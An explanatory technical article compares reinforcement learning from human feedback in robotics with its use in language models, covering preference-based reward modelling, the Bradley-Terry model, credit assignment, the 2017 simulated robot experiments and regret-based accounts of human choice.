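# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in robotics, and how it differs from its use in language models

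## Learning a goal from comparisons, in robots and in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. Usually, a person compares two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A computer fits a scoring function to many such choices, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, but the method is older than chatbots, and researchers developed much of it on simulated and physical robots and on video games. Papers on robots and games often call it preference-based reinforcement learning.

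The basic procedure is the same for robots and language models. But because a robot acts on physical objects, every trial takes real time and can cause permanent damage, which changes how engineers have to carry out each step.

### A robot arm and a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to set a full cup of coffee down on a table. Many times a second, its controller reads camera images and joint angles and sends a command to the motors. The function that maps these observations to commands is the arm's *policy*, now usually a neural network. A policy typically gives a probability for each possible action rather than one fixed action, so two attempts from the same position can differ. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, from the first movement to the release of the cup. A *segment* is a short clip from a trajectory.

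Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Each step of an attempt earns a number, the *reward*, and the algorithm changes the policy so that choices that led to more reward become more likely. As Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the aim, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the following average as large as possible:

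$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \,\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $r$ is the reward. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the trajectories the policy produces, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

What the robot learns then depends on $r$. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For the cup, somebody has to write the reward by hand, and "carefully" is hard to specify. A reward for the cup standing on the table is just as large if the arm slams it down. An engineer who then subtracts points for speed at contact may get an arm that creeps along for a minute, or one that stops a centimetre above the table and lets go. Subtracting points for spilled coffee requires a way to detect it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017),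 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the same point about cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often yields behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

A person could instead demonstrate the task, for instance by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and let an algorithm imitate the movement. This is reasonable for a task like handling a cup, but it works less well for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's, which people find hard to control well. Judging the robot's performance is easier for them. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the person to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback.

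Christiano and colleagues ruled out having a person score everything the robot does as too expensive, since modern reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people answer *queries*, in which they see two segments or trajectories and choose the better one. Each answer is a *comparison*. An algorithm then fits a *reward model*, a function that gives higher scores to the behaviour people preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy on these scores, with no person watching most of the attempts. In robotics these steps commonly repeat in a loop, so people keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes. Lambert describes the basic language-model version as a sequence that begins one step earlier, by training a model to follow a user's instructions.

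### From robot swarms to chatbots

The early work addressed problems where even an expert could supply neither a reward nor a demonstration. In a robot swarm, for example, the desired behaviour belongs to the group, so nobody knows what reward to give any single robot. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) motivated *APRIL* with this problem, noting that the expert can still watch and rank behaviours. They built on a 2011 scheme, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, in which the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and an algorithm fits a score to the rankings and uses it to construct new policies. The 2011 tests involved one robot in a maze and two robots interacting.

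The 2012 version used a simple score. The algorithm grouped the robot's raw sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each trajectory by the share of time it spent in each cluster, and learned a weight for every cluster. Akrour and colleagues also added a rule for picking the next demonstration to make the expert's answer as useful as possible. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two standard test problems, an underpowered car on a hill and a simulated cancer treatment. Both are far smaller problems than steering an arm from camera images. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later tried the approach on a physical robot, the small e-puck, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

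Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the expert compare short runs instead of assessing whole solutions, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Each query showed two runs from the same starting state, which lasted ten steps in most tasks and a few seconds in a bicycle-riding simulation. This required a simulator that could start from any chosen state. The "expert" in the experiments was a program that compared each run with a target policy hidden from the learner, so the results are good evidence of how few answers the algorithm needs but don't show how people would answer.

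Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017, training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from contractors' comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. In 2019, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* applied the method to text, training a language model with 774 million parameters on several tasks. Summarisation alone took 60,000 human labels. The labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the source, so the model learned to copy.

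OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* had people compare two summaries of the same Reddit post and fitted a reward model to their choices. It then trained the summariser to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for straying from the model it started from. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way beat one with 12 billion that had learned only by imitating human-written summaries. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the method to following instructions in general. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection.

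Language-model training has since moved far from that recipe. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces the reward model with an automatic check of whether a mathematics answer is correct or a program passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents, while human preferences serve the older purpose of making a model helpful and harmless. In the June 2026 Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert reviewed the published recipes and concluded that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Lambert also guessed that machine-generated data now has a much bigger role than human preferences. Several of the 2026 recipes train specialist models for fields such as mathematics and code, then train one general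 model to match them.

When developers still want preferences, they often get them from another AI model, in large part because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Human answers are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI answers are consistent but can push a model steadily in an unintended direction. Developers still use human data, and according to Lambert, many in the industry regard it as a major technical advantage.

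Robots can also be trained with an automatic check. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes training *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large pretrained networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions, with a reward of 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. A camera can probably show whether the cup ended up standing on the table, but comparisons are still useful for judging whether the movement looked careful to the person sitting there.

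### Deterministic text and uncertain physics

To find the probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a particular trajectory $\tau$, Lambert multiplies the probability of the starting situation by two factors for every step. Written out for the first two steps, this gives

$$P(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \times \big[\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\big] \times \big[\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\big] \times \cdots$$

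The term $\rho_0(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$. At step $t$, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a_t$, and $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the world then moves to state $s_{t+1}$. The formal difference between text and robots is in this last factor.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *CPGD* (2025) gives the usual definitions. The state is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens so far, $s_t = [x, y_{<t}]$, and the action is the next token, $a_t = y_t$. Adding that token to the text always gives the new state, $s_{t+1} = [x, y_{<t+1}]$, so the last factor is always 1 and drops out. No external environment changes in response to what the model does (*Thinking Machines*, 2025). Multiplying the model's own token probabilities therefore gives the exact probability of a whole answer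 to a given prompt.

Developers can go further and treat the entire answer as a single action, which ends the episode. Lambert presents standard RLHF for language models this way. The algorithm draws a prompt from a dataset, the model answers, and the reward model scores the answer once. The answer does not affect the next prompt. Implementations usually set $\gamma$ to 1, so rewards are not discounted.

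For the arm, the last factor is physics, including how far the fingers slip on the glaze, how the coffee sloshes and whether the table wobbles. Nobody can write it down exactly, and some of it is random in practice. Akrour and colleagues name sensor noise, actuator noise and the actions of other robots as reasons why one policy generates different trajectories. The arm's cameras also do not capture the full state, so in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* the next observation depends on "hidden environment dynamics". The contrast with language models is smaller in simulation, because many simulators are deterministic and some can restart from any stored state, but the arm eventually has to work on a real table.

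One result is that an engineer has to run a sequence of commands to find out where it will lead. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a framework for training VLAs by reinforcement learning, therefore needs a simulator running between the part that generates actions and the part that updates the policy. The model outputs a chunk of several actions at once to keep the motion smooth. The simulator executes the chunk and returns the observation from the end of it, and the model then produces the next chunk. Training a language model on single answers needs no equivalent component.

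Comparing attempts from the same starting state is also harder with a robot than with a language model. A developer can give a language model the same prompt a hundred times, so all the answers start from the same state and any difference between them comes from the model. With the arm, the first attempt has already moved the cup and perhaps emptied it. Wilson and colleagues could require a common starting state only because they used a simulator. Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could reset the system to an arbitrary state, so the two segments in each query generally began from different states, which they acknowledged makes the answers harder to interpret. A person may prefer a clip because the cup is already near the table, or because the fingers happened not to slip, and neither choice is much evidence of which policy is better.

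A language model also gets responses from outside when it holds a long conversation or operates other software, and Lambert notes that developers can model such cases as episodes with many steps. But developers can often restart the software from a saved copy, which they can't do with a robot's physical surroundings, such as a kitchen.

The remaining differences are more practical. A language model is already fluent when RLHF begins. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recounts that robot learning has historically trained a separate policy for each robot, task and environment. Robots have begun to get a comparable head start only with VLAs. People usually judge a language model's complete answer, but they often judge only a segment of a robot's behaviour. A trial with a language model takes only some computing time, and OpenAI could run a million summarising episodes. A trial on a physical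 arm lasts as long as the movement does, and then someone has to put the objects back in place. The simulated robots of 2017 learned from about 700 human answers per task, while OpenAI needed 60,000 labels to teach GPT-2 to summarise.

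## How comparisons become a reward function

Each of those 700 answers records only which of two clips a person preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step. Christiano and colleagues used a statistical model from 1952 to turn the preferences into rewards, and papers on both robots and language models still start from that model.

### From step rewards to a probability

The reward model, usually a neural network and written $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$, takes the robot's observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at one step and returns a number. The hat marks it as an estimate of what the person wants. Adding up the numbers over a clip of $k$ steps gives the clip's score:

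$$\hat{R} = \hat{r}(o_0, a_0) + \hat{r}(o_1, a_1) + \cdots + \hat{r}(o_{k-1}, a_{k-1})$$

If people supplied the correct reward for each step, fitting the network would be routine. They supply only choices, so the method needs an assumption about how a choice depends on the two scores. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published for ranking items from paired comparisons, supplies one. The chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

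$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(A)}}{e^{\hat{R}(A)} + e^{\hat{R}(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}(A) - \hat{R}(B))}}$$

The right-hand form comes from dividing top and bottom by $e^{\hat{R}(A)}$. It is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. They left out discounting within the clip, so equally good moments count the same whether they come at the start or the end.

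Suppose two clips of the arm lowering the cup last three steps each. The current reward model assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the steps of clip A, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 to those of clip B. The rewards add up to 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%.

Under this formula, the chance that a person picks the clip with the lower reward shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows. But people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is a coin flip. This lowers the prediction for A from 73% to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 71%.

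### How one answer changes the rewards

Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until it gives high probability to the answers people actually gave. The standard measure of failure is the *cross-entropy loss*, which sums the following over all comparisons:

$$-\big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

If the person chose A, then $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$, and the loss reduces to $-\log P(A \succ B)$. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. Christiano and colleagues also let people answer that they couldn't tell, and discarded those answers. *PrefMoE* (2026), a method for robots, still starts from the same probability and loss, including the half-votes for ties.

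In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the person picks B. The fitting algorithm reduces the loss using its slope with respect to each step's reward. Suppose the person picked A, and let $\Delta$ be A's score minus B's. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, and its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1 - P(A \succ B))$, here $-0.27$. Raising the reward of any step in A raises $\Delta$ by the same amount. Every step in A therefore gets the same upward push of 0.27, and every step in B gets an equal downward push.

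If the step rewards were separate numbers that the algorithm could change freely, moving each by a tenth of its push would give the following:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A, before | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 1.600 |
| Clip A, after | 0.227 | 0.527 | 0.927 | 1.681 |
| Clip B, before | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Clip B, after | 0.373 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.519 |

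The predicted chance of A rises from 73% to 76%. If the person had picked B, the pushes would have gone the other way and been almost three times as strong, at 0.73, because that answer was less likely under the prediction. The allowance for random answers limits the effect of mistakes. If someone hits the wrong key when the scores differ by 6, the plain formula pushes each step by almost 1.0. Assuming that one answer in ten is random reduces the push to about 0.04.

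A real network computes the reward for every step from the same weights instead of storing a separate number for each step. Updating those weights after a comparison therefore changes the rewards of different steps by different amounts, and also changes the rewards of similar steps in other clips. But the person's answer doesn't show whether they liked A for its slow descent or for its soft landing. Working this out is the problem of *credit assignment*.

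Enough varied clips can show which parts of a movement people prefer. Suppose a steady approach to the table appears about equally often in clips that people chose and clips they rejected, while a soft landing appears mostly in the ones they chose. Training then raises and lowers the reward for the approach by roughly equal amounts, but mostly raises the reward for the landing. With a few hundred answers, though, the changes to the approach's reward don't fully cancel. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that many different step rewards fit the same answer equally well. Step rewards of 1.6, 0 and 0 for clip A would predict the same 73%, but they would reward the arm only for the start of the movement.

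*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares learned step rewards with the true ones in a simulated task where a robot arm closes a box. The Bradley-Terry probability only requires the preferred clip to score slightly higher in total, and the learned rewards cluster in the middle of the range instead of distinguishing the steps that matter. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) used a model that predicts what happens next to estimate which moments of a clip are important, and steered the reward towards them. This recovered 20% more reward on average on MetaWorld, a set of simulated arm tasks, and 15% more on the DeepMind Control Suite, which is mostly simulated bodies learning to move.

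Taranovic and colleagues found that a model fitted to whole clips predicts much better when it scores whole clips than single steps. They therefore dropped step-by-step scoring and trained the policy to imitate whole clips, giving more weight to those with higher scores. This beat existing methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion. Their preference labels came from a program with access to expert measures of quality, so the gain doesn't depend on correcting human error. The gain suggests that the ordinary method gets usable step rewards from comparisons but loses a fair amount of the information in them.

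### The missing zero point

Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward at every step in the example changes the scores to 16.6 and 15.6, but the difference is still 1.0 and the prediction is still 73%. For two clips of length $k$, adding a constant $c$ to every step raises both scores by $c \times k$, which cancels in the difference, so no number of comparisons between equally long clips can determine $c$.

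Doubling every step reward, by contrast, doubles the difference and raises the predicted chance of A to 88%. The data therefore constrain the scale of the rewards, because more consistent answers imply larger gaps. But doubling all rewards does not change which policy is best, so Christiano and colleagues were able to rescale the fitted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

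If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, the constant gives them all the same bonus and the best policy stays the same. If an attempt can end early, the constant can reverse what the best policy does. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a simple maze where each step has a reward of −1, so the best policy heads straight for the goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever and keep collecting points. The comparisons fit both rewards equally well. Similarly, a robot arm whose attempt ends when the cup stands on the table could learn to hold the cup in the air.

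Knox and colleagues report this problem in mazes where an attempt ends at the goal. Without a correction, the standard model performed catastrophically, with real people's answers as well as simulated ones. They suggest this partly explains why researchers so often make every attempt the same length. They also propose a different model of how people choose, in which the constant does affect the predictions.

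### One score for a whole response

The language-model version removes the sum. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's summarisation project, fitted a function $r(x, y)$ that returns one number for a Reddit post $x$ and a complete summary $y$. With $y_w$ for the summary the labeller chose, $y_l$ for the other one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss for one comparison is

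$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Knox and colleagues describe this as the robot formula with segments one step long, since the whole summary counts as a single action.

Both summaries in a comparison belong to the same post, so adding 3 to the score of every summary of one post changes no prediction. The comparisons alone therefore do not determine how scores for different posts relate. Two robot clips usually begin in different situations, so a robot's reward model has to learn both how those situations compare and how well the robot acted in them. This function is harder to fit, but a controller needs it to choose which situations to head for.

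The reward networks differ greatly in size and starting point. Lambert describes the usual language reward model as a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, often read at the token that marks the end of the response. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters that could already summarise. The reward network for the simulated robots of 2017 had two layers of 64 units, which amounts to thousands of parameters, and it was not pretrained.

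When a language reward model is trained only on its score at the end of a response, its scores at earlier tokens are close to meaningless. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested how often seven models of different sizes gave the better of two responses the higher score. They did so 84% to 94% of the time at the final token, but only 48% to 60% of the time halfway through, where guessing gives 50%. Seeing just half of each response explains only part of this gap. When Nikulkov added penalties for scores that jump between neighbouring tokens or differ from the final score, the largest model's accuracy at the halfway point rose to 89%, with no new labels.

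A finer reward signal can help language models learn too. *SCAR* (2025) divides the final score among parts of the response using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule that splits a payoff by each participant's contribution. On three language tasks, training converged faster and reached higher scores than it did with a single number for the whole response. Still, the single number works and remains the standard for language models.

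A reward at each step helps a robot controller more than a language model because an untrained arm fails every time, whereas a language model starts out fluent and most of each answer is fine. Length alone doesn't explain the difference. The simulated robots made between 10 and 40 decisions a second, so placing a cup in ten seconds would take 100 to 400 decisions, and a long written answer contains as many tokens. With a single score at the end, one failure might rank above another, but it would take many attempts to determine which of several hundred actions made it better.

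A reward signal that arrives only when the robot completes the task does not show whether it is making progress, standing still or undoing earlier progress, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents human comparisons as a way to get a step-by-step reward without designing one from camera images.

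### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them, a body had to move to the right: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the Swimmer, the Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant, which also had to stay upright. In another, an arm called Reacher had to bring its tip to a target. The other two were balancing a single and a double pendulum. Each task already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the learner and used to measure how well the trained robot did. This let them compare learning from people with ordinary reinforcement learning.

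The researchers first changed the tasks so that the environment would not reveal the goal. In the original versions, an attempt ends early when, for example, the robot falls over, and a learner can infer from this that falling matters. The researchers replaced these early endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the learner had to discover through feedback. This also made all attempts equally long, so the unknown constant could do no harm. They also removed the original rewards' penalty for large motor torques, because people cannot see torque in a video.

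Most of the answers came from contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. An author answered instead on Reacher and Half-Cheetah because time was short. The contractors watched pairs of 1.5-second clips (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and took 3 to 5 seconds per query. At that speed, 700 queries take 35 to 60 minutes.

The contractors had written instructions defining good behaviour. For Hopper, they were to favour the robot whose centre moved further right and to break near-ties by height. For Reacher, they were to rank a clip spent entirely at a middling distance from the target above one spent partly near it and partly far away. They were also to judge only what happened in the clip. These rules bring people's answers closer to what the summing formula assumes. The eight tasks are therefore a good test of whether comparisons can transmit a known goal, but a weaker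 test of whether the formula describes how people judge movement without instructions.

A quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The rest showed the policy as it improved. People answered less often as training went on, and their rate had gradually fallen by half after two million simulated steps. *Trust region policy optimization*, a learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update, trained the policy on the predicted rewards while people were still answering.

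The researchers trained an *ensemble* of three reward networks instead of one. Each network got its own random resample of the answers, with about 37% of the data held back to check for overfitting. If a network did much worse on the held-back answers than on its training answers, the program increased a penalty on large weights. The reward for a step was the average of the three outputs after rescaling each one. To choose queries, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the three networks disagreed most.

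For comparison, the researchers replaced the person with a *scripted teacher*, a program that reads the hidden reward and always picks the clip with the higher total. They tested the method with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers. With 700, it came close to reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable and results varied more between runs. With 1,400, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. The researchers think the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

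Depending on the task, people's answers ranged from half as useful as the scripted teacher's to equally useful, except on Ant, where they were clearly better. The contractors had been told to put standing upright first, and this guided the robot better than the original reward's bonus for staying upright. Each human result comes from a single run, while the other curves average five, so small differences between people and the script are weak evidence. One contractor's irregular working hours made the Hopper curve uneven.

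The same paper tested the method on seven Atari games, with more mixed results. The reward network took raw screen images as input, and people answered 5,500 queries per game. Training on the script's answers worked roughly as well as training on the true score on BeamRider and Pong with 3,300 labels, but never did on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human answers, the program failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. It beat the same learning algorithm trained on the true score on the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. A day of computing cost about $25, while 5,000 labels would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The researchers concluded that collecting fewer labels would soon stop saving much money.

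### The backflip

All of these tasks already had a reward function, so solving them didn't require human feedback. The backflip was a better demonstration. The researchers taught Hopper to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, using 900 queries and less than an hour of a person's time. The policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of video, so the person saw about 1% of what the robot did.

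For comparison, OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplied backward rotation by a factor that depended on height, motor effort and backward movement. It worked, but they considered the result much less elegant than the flip learned from human feedback. That judgment covers one task and comes from the people who built the method, though the method was meant for tasks of this kind.

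The researchers also trained the Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, using 800 queries in under an hour, and a car in Enduro to stay level with other traffic, using about 1,300 queries. They gave the feedback for all three new behaviours themselves and knew what the algorithm needed, so an untrained person might have taken longer.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues trained Hopper to do a double backflip, using an ensemble of three reward networks of the same size as in 2017. They used 1,032 preferences, which took 34 minutes to collect. A person in their system compares groups of clips, and the program turns each answer into several pairwise preferences, so collecting them took fewer than 1,032 decisions.

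### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. On the robot tasks, they ran each version five times with 700 answers from the scripted teacher, so human error did not cause the differences between versions.

Collecting all the answers at the start of training made the results much worse. An early policy visits only some of the situations that a better one will reach, so the reward model learned only part of the goal, and the policy then pursued that part. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. In language-model work, developers often fit the reward model once, on a fixed set of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues took a middle course, collecting comparisons in large batches and retraining between them. They could rely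 on a policy that was competent from the start and a penalty for moving away from it. A robot that starts out falling over and learns to run changes far more during training.

Comparing single frames instead of clips also worked much worse. The researchers estimated that single frames would have required far more comparisons to match the results from clips. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this range and settled on one to two seconds.

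In some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement worked less well than picking pairs at random. The researchers called the disagreement rule a crude approximation and said that a query should ideally be chosen for how much information its answer is expected to provide. They also tried a single reward network with random queries, and a version without the penalty on large weights. Early experiments had suggested that the ensemble and the penalty helped, but the researchers drew no particular lesson from removing them when they discussed the results.

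The last change replaced comparisons with scores. The scripted teacher reported each clip's exact total reward, and the network learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains far more information than a choice between two clips. This is probably because totals vary enormously, from a robot lying on the floor to one running at full speed, so the largest totals dominate the error that the network is trained to reduce. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better. The researchers also preferred comparisons when the teachers were real people, because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

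Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) returned to having people judge clips one at a time in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. They note that a choice between two clips conveys one bit of information and cannot express that both clips are bad. In their method, a person rates each clip, for example as bad, neutral or good. The algorithm takes one clip from each category, ranks them by predicted total reward and penalises the reward model when this order differs from the order of the ratings. Because the method uses only the order of the ratings, it avoids the problem of scale that hurt exact scores in 2017.

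On six simulated robot tasks with scripted feedback, this method matched or beat three methods based on comparisons and an earlier one based on ratings. It learned significantly faster than all of them on three tasks and reached a higher final reward on four. It also needed half as much viewing as the comparison methods for the same number of answers, because each rating requires watching only one clip instead of two. When eight people supplied the ratings, their scales ranged from 4 to 12 categories, and they often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. The method still learned well from their ratings, and better than the earlier rating method did. Nobody in the study compared clips, so it did not test the 2017 claim that people are more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

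## What a person's choice between two movements means

The summing formula treats each answer as a noisy report of which clip contained more reward. This makes the reward easy to fit, but people may not judge movement this way. They may care more about whether the robot was doing the right thing, or about something that happened before the last few frames. Even sincere answers would then produce a reward that nobody intended.

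### Total reward or distance from the best

Suppose the robot arm's true reward is −1 for every step until the cup stands on the table, so the best policy gets it there quickly. Two clips each last two steps and start with the cup five steps from the table. In clip A the arm moves towards the table, and in clip B it moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summing formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but almost anyone would choose A.

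Knox and colleagues, who give a similar example on a grid, propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available from the same starting point. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip of $k$ steps is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big[\, r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{k-1} + V^*(s_k) \,\big]$$

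The sum in brackets is the reward earned during the clip plus the most the robot can still earn afterwards. In the example, $V^*(s_0)$ is −5. Clip A ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The chance of choosing a clip is again a logistic function, this time of the difference in regret, which gives A a 98% chance of being chosen.

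The two accounts can also rank clips in opposite orders. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip ranks higher under the summing formula, because the first car has lost no reward yet and the second has lost some. The second clip ranks higher under the regret account, because a scrape was the best result that car could still get, while the first car gave up a safe position.

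When luck affects the result, Knox and colleagues measure regret by comparing the expected value of each action with that of the best action, regardless of the actual outcome. A correct grip on a cup therefore adds no regret even if the cup slips because of a wet patch on the glaze, and a bad grip adds regret even if the arm doesn't drop the cup.

To test the accounts on people, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge a delivery van's movements on a ten-by-ten grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost one or two for each move. The workers first learned the game by playing it, with the points presented as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

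On answers not used for fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for the summing formula and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50%, respectively, for the person's actual answer. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still depended on how much the van's prospects improved between the start and end of each clip, which the summing formula ignores.

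The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With about 20 to 90 answers, fitting by regret led to a near-perfect policy more often than the other method did. With about 180 or more, both methods always led to one, though regret usually still did slightly better.

Regret is easier to calculate in the grid, because a computer can work out the best policy there. On a robot, the best policy has to be found for a reward function that changes with every batch of answers. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a library of policies prepared in advance, and the later method Contrastive Preference Learning avoids the calculation by fitting the policy directly. The regret account also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when the robot's body is unfamiliar.

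*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but an engineer fits the usual summing formula anyway. The fitted numbers then estimate how far each action falls short of the best one, rather than its reward. A perfect fit would do little harm, because the best action in every state would score 0 and all others would score below 0, so the best policy would still have the highest total. But the formula doesn't determine the overall level of the numbers, so an arm whose attempt ends at the goal could again earn points by delaying.

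Language-model developers can mostly ignore this dispute. Knox and colleagues point out that the two accounts agree when both options start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. The starting values are then equal and no further reward can follow, so the options can differ only in summed reward. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet all three conditions, but two robot clips usually meet none.

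Another option is to change how people answer. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) pursues this idea, using training and question interfaces to bring people's answers in line with a chosen preference model.

### Rewards that depend on what came before

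In the usual robot version of either account, the reward for a step depends only on the current observation and action. This is not enough for an instruction such as "wipe the table, then put the cloth away". When the arm puts the cloth away, the camera image may look the same whether or not the table has been wiped, because crumbs and thin grease barely show. Both cases must then get the same reward for that step, so the arm can skip the wiping. A language reward model avoids this problem because its input includes all the text so far.

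Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, gave the robot's reward model access to the history. They kept the logistic function but changed the score of a clip with $H$ steps to

$$\hat{R} = w_1\, \hat{r}(\text{step } 1) + w_2\, \hat{r}(\text{steps } 1\text{–}2) + \cdots + w_H\, \hat{r}(\text{steps } 1\text{–}H)$$

The reward at each step can now depend on everything earlier in the clip. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and allow for people basing their choice on a few striking moments. In one maze recording, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal, and in another when it flipped onto its back. The network can use the whole clip, including later steps, to calculate each weight, but the policy's training uses only the rewards.

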